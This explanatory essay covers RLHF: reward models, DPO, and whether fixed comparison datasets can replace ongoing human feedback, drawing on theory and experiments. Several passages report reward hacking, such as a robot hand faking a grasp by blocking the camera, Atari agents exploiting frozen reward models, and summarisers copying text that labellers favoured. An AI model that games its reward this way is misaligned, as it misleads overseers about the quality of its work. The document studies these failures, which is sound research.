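# Can a fixed set of human comparisons replace ongoing human feedback in training a superintelligent AI?

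## How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system toward goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as giving helpful answers or summarising an article well. People compare pairs of the system's outputs and pick the better output in each pair. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these picks to score any output, and further training pushes the AI toward outputs that score well. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as now used alongside imitation of written examples and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

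Collecting human comparisons is expensive, which raises the question of how long developers need to keep doing it. A developer can collect comparisons once and keep training on them, or can keep asking people to compare the AI's latest outputs. The choice is hardest for a superintelligent AI, one that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, including judging its own work. Such a system would probably produce outputs that are unlike anything in the old comparisons and that people would struggle to judge.

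### From choices to scores

RLHF took its modern form in work on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people two clips of an AI's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. People typically answered in three to five seconds. About an hour of these comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which the team saw no clear way to write a reward by hand. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text.

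Training adjusts the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt. Developers sample two outputs for the same prompt and show them to a person, called the labeller. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on several language models. Models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and advised checking a recent source. The labeller preferred the longer answer. The dataset records the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but not whether the labeller chose on accuracy, caution or length.

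Comparing two answers gives less information than marking each out of ten, but people are better at it. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Picking the better of two answers is also far easier than writing a good one.

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects those numbers to people's choices. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

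$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two options have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will split evenly between them. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring option 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

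Training needs a measure of how wrong the current scores are, and the standard one (the loss) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the choice the labeller actually made:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{winner}}-r_{\text{loser}})}}$$

If the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 1 point above the Zuma answer, the loss on that comparison is 0.31. With a 2-point gap, the loss falls to 0.13. If the model instead scored the Zuma answer 2 points higher, the loss would be 2.13, and training would adjust the network's weights strongly to raise the Ramaphosa answer's score relative to the Zuma answer's. This training is logistic regression on score differences, and it produces the reward model whose scores best fit all the comparisons together.

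Because the formula uses only the differences between scores, adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change any prediction, as Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*. The scores therefore rank answers to the same prompt but don't measure their absolute quality, so the top-ranked answer may still be bad.

The formula also assumes that all labellers judge by one common scale, with some noise, which is not quite true. Liu and colleagues note that labellers differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, among other ways. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), labellers comparing summaries of Reddit posts agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues built human error into the formula by assuming a 10%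 chance that the labeller answers at random.

### Training the policy on the scores

Once the reward model exists, the policy can practise against it without anyone watching. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the ones that scored well. Left alone, this process tends to find outputs that exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Write $\pi$ for the policy in training, $\pi_0$ for the policy it started from, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the output. The quantity that training maximises is then

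$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

An output that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start has a log ratio of 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty lowers its reward by 0.23 points. The average of this log ratio over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved, in units called nats. Stiennon and colleagues use the KL penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training, though how well it does the second has to be tested by experiment.

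The best possible policy under this penalty multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. With $\beta = 1$, an extra point of score makes an output about 2.7 times likelier relative to other outputs. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. Small errors in the scores can therefore cause large errors in behaviour. At $\beta = 0.1$, an output that the reward model overrates by half a point ends up about 150 times likelier, relative to other outputs, than it should be.

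Best-of-n sampling is a cruder way to use a reward model, without reinforcement learning. The developer leaves the policy unchanged, samples $n$ outputs for a prompt, and keeps the one with the highest score. This also moves the outputs away from the starting distribution, by $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats, a formula that Stiennon and colleagues use. For $n = 64$, that is about 3.2 nats. Researchers like the method for experiments because the formula lets them control the pressure on the reward model by choosing $n$.

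Direct preference optimization (DPO) goes the other way and drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known form of the best policy and solved it for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ would take a great deal of computation to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only this difference. Substituting it into the loss above gives a loss on the policy itself. Training raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, most strongly on comparisons that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's, the implied preference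 for the winner is still only 53%, so the policy still has much to learn from that pair.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the policy itself as an implicit reward model instead of training a separate one, so it still assumes that a reward function underlies people's comparisons. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons and doesn't sample from the policy during training. The set changes only if the developer collects new comparisons from labellers and runs DPO again.

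### What may stay fixed

Every version of RLHF with a reward model uses simulated human feedback nearly all the time, because the reward model stands in for the person between queries. Christiano and colleagues collected human feedback on less than 1% of the AI's interactions with its environment. Ziegler and colleagues trained their summarising policies on two million sampled outputs and at most 60,000 human judgements, even though labellers kept working throughout. Since ongoing feedback also relies on a simulation, the dispute is about whether the comparisons used to train the reward model can stay the same while the policy changes.

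Even general accounts of the method differ on this. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make it part of the definition that a human in the loop keeps refining the objective. Rafailov and colleagues describe the standard pipeline with a "static dataset of comparisons". In practice a developer has three options:

- A fixed dataset. People make all their comparisons before training starts, on outputs of the starting policy or of other models, and nobody adds to them afterwards.
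- Batched feedback, also called iterated RLHF. People compare a batch of outputs, the developer retrains the reward model and then trains the policy against it, and the next batch comes from the new policy.
- Fully ongoing feedback. People judge the current policy's outputs while it trains, and the reward model keeps changing underneath it.

Ziegler and colleagues tried fully ongoing feedback and became wary of it. They retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, kept at least 1,000 questions queued for labellers, and paused training whenever the labels fell behind schedule. A bug in any part of the system stopped all of it, and they often had to switch to a fixed dataset to find the bug. They recommended collecting labels in batches as a compromise between ongoing feedback and a fixed dataset.

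Papers on this subject use "offline" in different ways. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the common usage, in which "offline" training uses only a pre-collected dataset and "online" training gathers more comparisons along the way. Stiennon and colleagues call their own procedure "offline" even though they alternated between large batches of labelling and retraining. Their results come from batched feedback, but the word "offline" could lead readers to count them as evidence about a fixed set of comparisons.

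### Two ways for a score to be wrong

The case for fresh comparisons starts from the problem that a score fitted to old comparisons can be wrong about options unlike any that were compared. Suppose a cook has notes on a hundred tastings, each comparing a pot of soup with half a teaspoon of salt to a pot with a whole teaspoon. The tasters nearly always preferred the saltier pot. A score that fits these notes may well go up with salt, and a cook who follows it without calling the tasters back will empty the whole packet into the pot. The tasters were right every time and the notes are accurate, but none of the soups they tasted was anything like this one.

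This difference between the outputs in the dataset and those the trained policy produces is called distribution shift. A dataset's coverage of a policy is how well it represents that policy's outputs. In an example from Zhao that is closer to language models, a labeller compares two answers to a medical question and prefers the cautious one to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. That choice doesn't show how much the labeller valued caution or brevity, or how they would choose between two longer answers. If training then pushes the policy toward long, heavily hedged answers, the reward model's scores for those answers will be guesses.

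One more tasting would have saved the soup. But suppose the cook had also added a poisonous mushroom that tastes fine. The tasters would approve of it today, tomorrow and in every later batch. So the gap between the score an output gets, $\hat r$, and the score it deserves, $r^*$, has two parts. With $h$ for the score that matches the labellers' own verdict,

$$\hat r - r^* = (\hat r - h) + (h - r^*)$$

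The term $\hat r - h$ is reward model error, which occurs when the reward model fails to predict what the labellers would choose. Fresh labels on the policy's current outputs can reduce it. The term $h - r^*$ is labeller error, which occurs when the labellers choose differently from how they would if they fully understood the output. Averaging over many labels removes most random slips but not the mistakes that labellers share. A reward model that predicts the labellers more accurately also reproduces these shared mistakes more closely.

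*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) recounts an example in which developers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who saw only flat images of the scene. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, so that it looked as if it was grasping it. More labels from the same camera angle would have brought more approval of the same behaviour. A second camera might have helped, but by changing what labellers could see, which is different from asking them more often. Casper and colleagues class carelessness among labellers as a problem that better practice within RLHF could address. They class people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks as fundamental, meaning that overcoming it would take something other than RLHF.

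Ziegler and colleagues also found labeller error in their summarising experiments, even though they collected new labels throughout training. Their policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. The same labellers also preferred a text's first three sentences, copied mechanically, to the human-written summary, so the reward model was not the source of this preference. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. This isn't a clear-cut case of labeller error, since the instructions never told labellers to penalise copying. Still, ongoing feedback did not correct the mistake, and the researchers thought that its pace had made the mistake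 harder to notice.

### The appeal of a fixed dataset

That last point is one reason developers would like to collect comparisons only once. With a finished dataset, they can look for careless labellers before training starts. Ziegler and colleagues, who collected comparisons during training, sometimes identified a poor labeller only after that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model.

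Collecting new comparisons also takes money and time. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for human comparisons costs about half a million dollars, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and buyers have to book labellers for mathematics or coding weeks ahead. If a policy needs new comparisons at every stage, its training schedule depends on that supply. Existing datasets avoid this wait, and Rafailov and colleagues mention wanting to reuse public ones as a practical matter in DPO.

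A fixed dataset is also easier to audit. Stiennon and colleagues released all 64,832 of their summary comparisons, so anyone can check them for bias and train a new reward model on the same data. To repeat a run that collected feedback throughout training, an auditor would also need every intermediate version of the policy, because each version determined which outputs the labellers saw next.

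## What theory says a fixed dataset can and cannot teach

How much a developer gives up for these conveniences depends on which outputs the old comparisons contain. Suppose a policy can answer a prompt in only three ways, A, B and C. Before training, it gives A and B about equally often and C 0.1% of the time. The developer samples 10,000 pairs of answers and asks people to compare them. Only about 20 of the 20,000 answers are C.

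After training, the policy gives C 90% of the time, which makes C 900 times as common in its outputs as in the data. The standard measure of coverage is the largest such ratio for any prompt and output. If $\mu$ is the distribution that the dataset's outputs came from, the coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\kappa = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

A high coefficient means poor coverage. The coefficient is 1 for a policy whose outputs have the same distribution as the data, and 900 for the trained policy in the example.

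A small lead can cause such a shift. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 0.91 points over A and B raises C from 0.1% of outputs to 90%. The Bradley-Terry formula gives C roughly that lead if it won 14 of its 20 comparisons. But with only 20 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about zero to 1.9 points, so C may be no better than A or B. By contrast, people compared A with B about 5,000 times, which is enough to estimate the gap between them to within 0.06 points.

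The KL penalty doesn't prevent the shift either. The trained policy is about 5.9 nats from where it started, so the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.59 points. The average score rises by 0.82 points, which is more than the penalty.

### Why errors grow as coverage worsens

Developers can measure a reward model's error on data like the data it learned from. If the mean squared error there is 0.01, the reward model could be exactly right about A and B but wrong about C by about 3.2 points, because C makes up only 0.1% of the data. Once C makes up 90% of the outputs, the mean squared error is about 9, which is 900 times as large. In general, the mean squared error on a policy's outputs can be up to $\kappa$ times the error on the data.

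*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a bound on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. If $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error on the data, the shortfall is at most a constant times $\kappa\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The bound contains the coefficient $\kappa$ rather than its square root because the proof compares pairs of outputs, and each output contributes its own ratio. If $\kappa$ doubles, the error on the data has to fall to a quarter to keep the bound the same.

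This is a worst case, in which comparisons of A and B give no information about C. Real reward models generalise from one output to another. Song and colleagues also analyse a simple setting where an output's true score is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose people compared long accurate answers with long inaccurate ones, and long inaccurate answers with short inaccurate ones. If accuracy and brevity each add a fixed amount to the score, these comparisons determine the score of a short accurate answer, even though nobody has seen one. The data therefore need to cover the features, but not every output. In this setting, DPO can raise the probability of the best output even when that output is not in the dataset.

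This holds only if the true score follows the same simple rule outside the data. The cook's score for the soup was also a weighted sum of features, with salt as the only feature, and it fitted the tastings well.

### Two ways to use the same comparisons

In its main result, *The Importance of Online Data* compares two ways of training on a fixed dataset, DPO and standard RLHF. Theorists often call standard RLHF "online" because it samples from the current policy during training, but no person judges the new outputs. The result is therefore about how to use existing comparisons and is not evidence that people need to keep making new ones.

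Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, meaning a limit on the coefficient of every possible policy. Language models cannot meet this requirement in practice. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about $10^{235}$ answers of 50 tokens. At least one of them must have a starting probability of $10^{-235}$ or less, so a policy that always gave that answer would have a coefficient of at least $10^{235}$.

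Now suppose the example lacks global coverage: the starting policy never gives C, and the dataset has no comparisons with it. DPO computes an implied score for each output from the policy's probabilities. A policy whose implied scores for A and B are both 0.01 points too low still fits the comparisons perfectly, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between scores. But with $\beta = 0.1$, this error lowers the probabilities of A and B by about 10% each. Probabilities have to sum to one, so the missing 10% goes to C. The DPO loss does not favour a policy that avoids C over this one.

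Standard RLHF needs less coverage because it computes the KL penalty on the outputs that the policy actually produces, so it penalizes the policy for giving outputs that the starting policy rarely or never gave. If all the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy can't end up more than $2R/\beta$ nats from the starting policy, so the data have to cover only the policies within that distance. Without this limit on scores, a reward model could score an unseen output so highly that the policy would move to it despite the penalty. In practice, developers often impose a limit by clipping or rescaling the scores.

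The guarantee is weak, though. With scores between $-1$ and $1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the permitted distance is 20 nats, but the policy in the first example reached a coefficient of 900 at less than 6 nats.

Song and colleagues tested their explanation by adding a KL penalty to DPO and computing it on fresh, unlabelled outputs. On Reddit summaries, the change raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 44.4% to 50.5%, with GPT-4 as the judge, and lowered its KL divergence from 69 nats to 49. The new method still did worse than standard RLHF, so coverage probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

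*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the separation. It proves that DPO and standard RLHF have exactly the same best solutions, whatever the coverage and however many comparisons there are. Its two main assumptions are that training finds the exact optimum and that the reward model can express the same set of scoring rules as the policy.

The papers share three authors, and their results are compatible. If the reward model's scores are limited, the reward model and the policy can no longer express the same preferences. Without the limit, a reward model could give the unseen C any score and fit the comparisons equally well, so standard RLHF would have the same problem as DPO.

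Swamy and colleagues also point out that sampling more outputs from the policy can't reveal anything new about what people prefer, because the scores come from a reward model fitted to the same old comparisons. Surprisingly, sampling still helps in practice. They compared training with and without it on Reddit summaries, using the same starting model, human comparisons and loss. For the version with sampling, they drew 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and the worst. In a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, this raised a DPO-trained model's win rate against human-written summaries from 49.7% to 59.3%, while a second pass over the original comparisons raised it to only 52.2%.

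Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A neural network can learn a simple scoring rule from fewer examples than it would need to learn a complicated way of writing. Fitting the reward model first therefore narrows the search to policies optimal for some simple scoring rule, while DPO searches among all policies. Consistent with this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for sampling barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that sampling works just by supplying more training examples.

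The later version adds two tests in which judging should be no easier than writing. One asked for two-word summaries. The other scored each summary by how closely its words matched a hidden reference text, so a perfect judge would have to know the text and could copy it out. If the explanation is right, sampling should stop helping in both tests. Sampling added about one point to the win rate on the two-word summaries and nothing on the matching task. The tests are good, but they cover only small models and one kind of writing. If the explanation holds more widely, a fixed dataset can teach more than DPO learns from it, but no more than the information in its comparisons allows.

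### Caution where the data are thin

Both methods treat the estimated score as correct. In the first example, they act on C's estimated lead of 0.91 points even though the true lead could be zero. Pessimism corrects for this by lowering the scores of outputs about which the data provide little information. A pessimistic method might score C at the bottom of its confidence interval, where its lead is about zero, and the policy would keep producing C about 0.1% of the time. This is a sensible precaution if C's 14 wins were luck, but it means the policy rarely produces C even if C really is better.

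Pessimism reduces the coverage requirement from all policies to one. The trained policy will do about as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover others badly. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, get this guarantee by splitting the comparisons into separate subsets and training a DPO-style policy on each. They then adjust the policies to the same scale and base each output's probability on the lowest that any of them assigns to it, so an output becomes likely only if all the policies favour it. If one subset contains most of C's wins, the policies trained on the other subsets keep C's probability low.

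Barla and colleagues report improvements over DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. But their proof covers only the tabular setting, in which the list of prompts and answers is finite and the model learns about each one separately, so the proof doesn't account for how language models generalise.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that under some conditions developers can skip the resource-intensive step of estimating uncertainty. A greedy method fits the scores and uses them without adjusting for uncertainty. It works because the KL penalty already limits how far the best policy can move from the starting policy. If true scores lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can't make any output more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the starting policy. Data from the starting policy therefore cover, at least to some degree,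 every policy that could turn out to be best. With a fixed dataset, halving the shortfall takes about twice as many comparisons, the same rate as the best earlier results for pessimistic methods under the Bradley-Terry formula.

The conditions are demanding. The reward model must be able to express the true scoring rule, and the number of comparisons that the proof requires includes a factor of $(6/\beta)\,e^{2/\beta+1}$, which is about 120 when $\beta = 1$ and about 79 billion when $\beta = 0.1$. Greedy training may need far fewer comparisons in practice, but the proof doesn't show this. In the simulations by Wu and colleagues, which had six possible answers and $\beta = 1$, greedy methods did almost as well as methods that deliberately explore uncertain answers.

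In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) gets a faster rate by checking only whether the reward model ranks the best answer first, not whether the policy gives every answer the right probability. By this measure, the expected loss from choosing the wrong answer falls exponentially as the fixed dataset grows. The result requires that the comparisons come from the starting policy, that this policy can give the best answer, that the reward model can express the true scores, and that the best answer leads the others by a clear margin.

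This is probably the strongest theoretical result in favour of a fixed dataset, but poor coverage can still make the exponential decline very slow. If two candidate scoring rules disagree only about C, their predictions can differ only on the 0.2% of comparisons that include C. In Kang's bound, the rate of decline depends on the square of the difference in average loss, so making C ten times rarer makes the guaranteed decline a hundred times slower. Kang's simulation avoided such difficulties. Its six possible answers were equally common in the data, and he searched through randomly generated problems until he found one with a large enough margin, the 47th.

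### Reweighting old comparisons

Pessimism holds the policy back where the reward model may be wrong. A developer could instead try to improve the reward model there without collecting new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) do this in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by giving more weight to the old comparisons that most resemble the policy's current outputs.

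The method is a form of importance weighting, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution using samples from another. If an output is now three times as likely as when people compared it, each old example of it should count three times. A comparison has a winner, $y_w$, and a loser, $y_l$, so its weight is the product of two ratios:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

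The weight doesn't include the probability that a person prefers one output to the other, because that probability is the same whichever policy produced them and so cancels. Multiplying each comparison's loss by $w$ and averaging estimates the loss on the current policy's outputs.

This matters most when the reward model is too simple to match people's choices everywhere. Ordinary training then puts the model's errors on outputs that the starting policy rarely produced. Ackermann and colleagues show that in this case, even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy may not lead to the best trained policy. Weighting moves the errors away from the outputs that the policy currently produces.

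In the first example, C is now 900 times as common as before, while A and B are each a tenth as common. A comparison of C with A gets a weight of 90, and a comparison of A with B gets 0.01. The 20 comparisons with C make up about 95% of the total weight, and the other 9,980 together count about as much as one of them. The weights emphasize the right comparisons, but there are still only 20 of them to learn from. This is why the error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight.

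If the dataset contained no examples of C, there would be none to weight. The formula requires only that the starting policy could have produced each output. Nearly every language model meets this condition because it gives every possible answer some tiny probability, but a finite dataset won't contain most of those answers. The method also needs the starting policy's probability for every answer in the dataset, which rules out many datasets whose answers came from other companies' models.

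The experiments used a large reward model in place of human labellers. In up to three stages, the researchers trained a policy, retrained its reward model on the reweighted comparisons, and then continued training. On Reddit summaries, a model with 1 billion parameters won 73.6% of comparisons against the reference summaries, up from 62.9% with standard RLHF. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. On a chatbot task the gains were only three or four points.

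The reweighting probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. Large weights make training unstable, so the researchers flattened them by raising each to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of 90 into 1.005, and even a weight of a trillion into 1.03. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the policy at the end of the previous stage, which lets the policy move further from the original. In a separate run without reweighting, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Each comparison used only one random seed, so a difference of a point or two could be chance. The experiments show that a developer can get more out of a fixed dataset, but they are weak evidence for the theory behind the weights.

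### What new comparisons add

Going back to the labellers solves the shortage. If the policy that gives C 90% of the time produces another 10,000 pairs, about 1,800 of them will compare C with A or B. That reduces the uncertainty in C's estimated lead from about a point in either direction to about a tenth of a point. If C turns out to be no better than the others, the next round of training will make it rare again.

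The policy's mistakes thus determine which comparisons it produces next. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that this dependence can make batched feedback much more efficient than a fixed dataset. In their analysis, people or an AI compare outputs from the current policy, DPO updates the policy, and the cycle repeats. If the first batch is large enough, the update brings the policy closer to the best one. Outputs from the improved policy cover the best policy better, so the next batch is more informative and brings the policy closer still. The error shrinks by a constant factor in each round until the batch size limits further progress.

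Their results allow a rough comparison of cost. Let $\epsilon$ be the error that the developer will accept in the policy's parameters, and let $R$ limit how far the best policy may be from the starting one. Kim and colleagues use a version of the coverage coefficient based on features, but it plays the same role as $\kappa$. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the numbers of comparisons needed are

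$$\text{fixed: } \frac{\kappa}{\epsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{batched: } \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\ \kappa\ln\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right)$$

With $\kappa = 900$, $R = 7$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a fixed dataset needs about 90,000 comparisons and batched feedback about 5,000. Poor coverage increases the number of comparisons a fixed dataset needs for every gain in precision, whereas with batched feedback most of the extra comparisons are needed in the early rounds.

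Even with batched feedback, the first batch has to be very large if the starting policy almost never gives good answers, because that batch is sampled from the starting policy, as a fixed dataset would be. The figure for the fixed dataset is also a worst case. It comes from a starting policy that Kim and colleagues constructed to be difficult, and it applies only to comparisons sampled from that policy.

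A developer who can choose which outputs to compare may do much better. Kim and colleagues describe a way to select outputs before training so that their features are as informative as possible. If half of each batch comes from this selection and half from the current policy, two rounds are enough and the bound no longer depends on the coverage coefficient. The developer would need to know the relevant features in advance and compute a selection for every prompt, which would be hard with a real language model. Still, the result shows that some of the benefit of ongoing feedback comes from comparing a better range of outputs, and a well-planned fixed dataset could provide part of that benefit.

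Sampling only from the current policy also has a drawback. If the policy gives C 90% of the time, 81% of the new pairs compare C with itself and provide no information. For ongoing feedback, Wu and colleagues analyse a procedure that takes one output from the current policy and one from the starting policy. In the example, about 90% of the pairs would then compare C with A or B.

### What the theorems take for granted

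All these results assume that people's choices follow a fixed pattern, and most assume the Bradley-Terry formula, with a single reward function behind every label. The formula rules out cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that such cycles occur because different qualities can decide different comparisons.

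Pooling labels from many people can also hide disagreement among them. Suppose 60% of labellers always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a long one. The formula gives the short answer a lead of 0.4 points, just as it would if everyone had the same weak preference for it. Swamy and colleagues say it is not reasonable to assume a single reward function for pooled labels, though most of their analysis does so. Wu and colleagues also prove a version of their result without a reward function, but that version still measures success by the labellers' preferences.

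For superintelligent AI, the theorems' most important assumption is that the labels reflect the true reward. In the notation used for the soup, this means that the labellers' score, $h$, equals the score an output deserves, $r^*$. The theorems bound reward model error, $\hat r - h$, but not labeller error, $h - r^*$. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that if the source of the labels is not exact, the policy will converge to that source's preferences.

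Suppose labellers prefer C because it contains a serious mistake they can't see. With a fixed dataset, a pessimistic method would keep C rare, because 20 comparisons are too few to establish that people like it. Another round of labelling would establish that they do, and the policy would then give C nearly all the time.

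## Experiments comparing frozen feedback with feedback collected during training

Theory shows how a fixed dataset can fail, but not how often it does in practice. The first experiments on the question used video games and simulated robots because both have a built-in score. Researchers can hide the score from the AI, train it only on comparisons between clips of behavior, and then use the score to check how well it performs. They can also have a program answer the comparisons by picking whichever clip scored higher. This synthetic labeller makes no mistakes about the score, so any remaining failure comes from the reward model or the training.

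### Early tests on games

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried freezing the reward model as one of several ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see how much it matters. Their full method spread its queries throughout training. In the ablation, they made all the queries at the start, when the policy was untrained. A synthetic labeller answered 700 queries for each robotics task and about 5,500 for each Atari game.

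The frozen version did badly, and sometimes strangely. In Pong, where each player scores when the other misses the ball, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and settled into extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. This is probably because an untrained player misses most balls and almost never scores. Clips of its play show many lost points and hardly any won ones, so the reward model could learn that missing is bad without learning that scoring is good, even though every label was correct.

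Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback in general "needs to be intertwined with RL learning". That is a broad conclusion to draw from this ablation, because random play shows a labeller almost nothing of what good play looks like. A language model can already write competent answers before RLHF begins, so its early outputs include far more good behaviour than random play does.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave the frozen reward model much better data. They trained agents on nine Atari games, using recordings of expert play and comparisons. On the fullest schedule, a synthetic labeller made 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest spread over 50 million steps of training. The researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run in each game and trained a new agent against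 it from scratch. The frozen model had already learned from clips of every stage of the original agent's training.

The new agents did not do significantly better than agents trained with continuing feedback in any of the nine games, even though they had a finished reward model from their first step. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed while the true score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. When feedback continues, a labeller sees such behaviour as soon as it becomes common and can mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues also saw the score dip and the predicted reward rise in some runs with continuing feedback, but the exploitation persisted only when they froze the reward model.

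So comparisons that were good enough to train one agent were not good enough to train another on the same game. This counts against collecting a dataset once and reusing it for each new model. The evidence is thin, though. The collapse happened in three of the nine games, all three chosen by the researchers because they are hard to explore, and the published curves of the collapse show a single run per game.

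In the same experiments, ongoing feedback could close loopholes in the reward model, but it did not prevent problems caused by the labellers' own judgements. When human contractors replaced the synthetic labeller, agents did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, even though the contractors kept labelling throughout. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. The reward model learned this preference, and the agents got stuck repeating fruitless moves that earned the predicted reward.

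### Easy styles and hard summaries

Ziegler and colleagues ran this comparison on language models in 2019, with mixed results. In their style tasks, a model added about a sentence to a passage from a book, and labellers chose the most cheerful, or the most vividly descriptive, of four continuations. Fixed data did as well as ongoing feedback on these tasks. With 5,000 labels each, the two policies each won half of the cheerfulness comparisons, and the policy trained on fixed data won 48% of the descriptiveness comparisons. Increasing the fixed dataset to 20,000 labels made little difference.

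Labellers preferred summaries from the model trained with ongoing feedback to those from the model trained with frozen feedback, when each used 60,000 labels. The paper gives the preference rate for Reddit posts as 71% in the introduction and 64% in the table of human evaluations. The table also gives 65% for news articles. Each comparison in the table covers 1,024 articles with three labellers apiece, so sampling error is only about 3 points either way.

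Chance variation between training runs is a bigger worry, because the team could not afford to repeat its runs with human labellers. In the same human evaluations, the Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, and Ziegler and colleagues attributed such oddities to noise. They also scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with human-written summaries. Ongoing feedback scored 3 points higher on news articles and barely higher on Reddit posts, but they warned that the gap might be "largely noise".

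Another problem is that the labellers who trained the policies also judged which was better, and these labellers liked copied sentences. A policy that keeps getting their labels can learn that preference more closely and then win more of their votes. Copying does keep a summary accurate, though, so the win reflects more than the labellers' taste. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 and 29 accurate from the policies with ongoing feedback, against 6 and 6 from the starting model. They describe the fixed-data summaries of Reddit posts as often inaccurate. Still, labellers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained policy's output, by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news.

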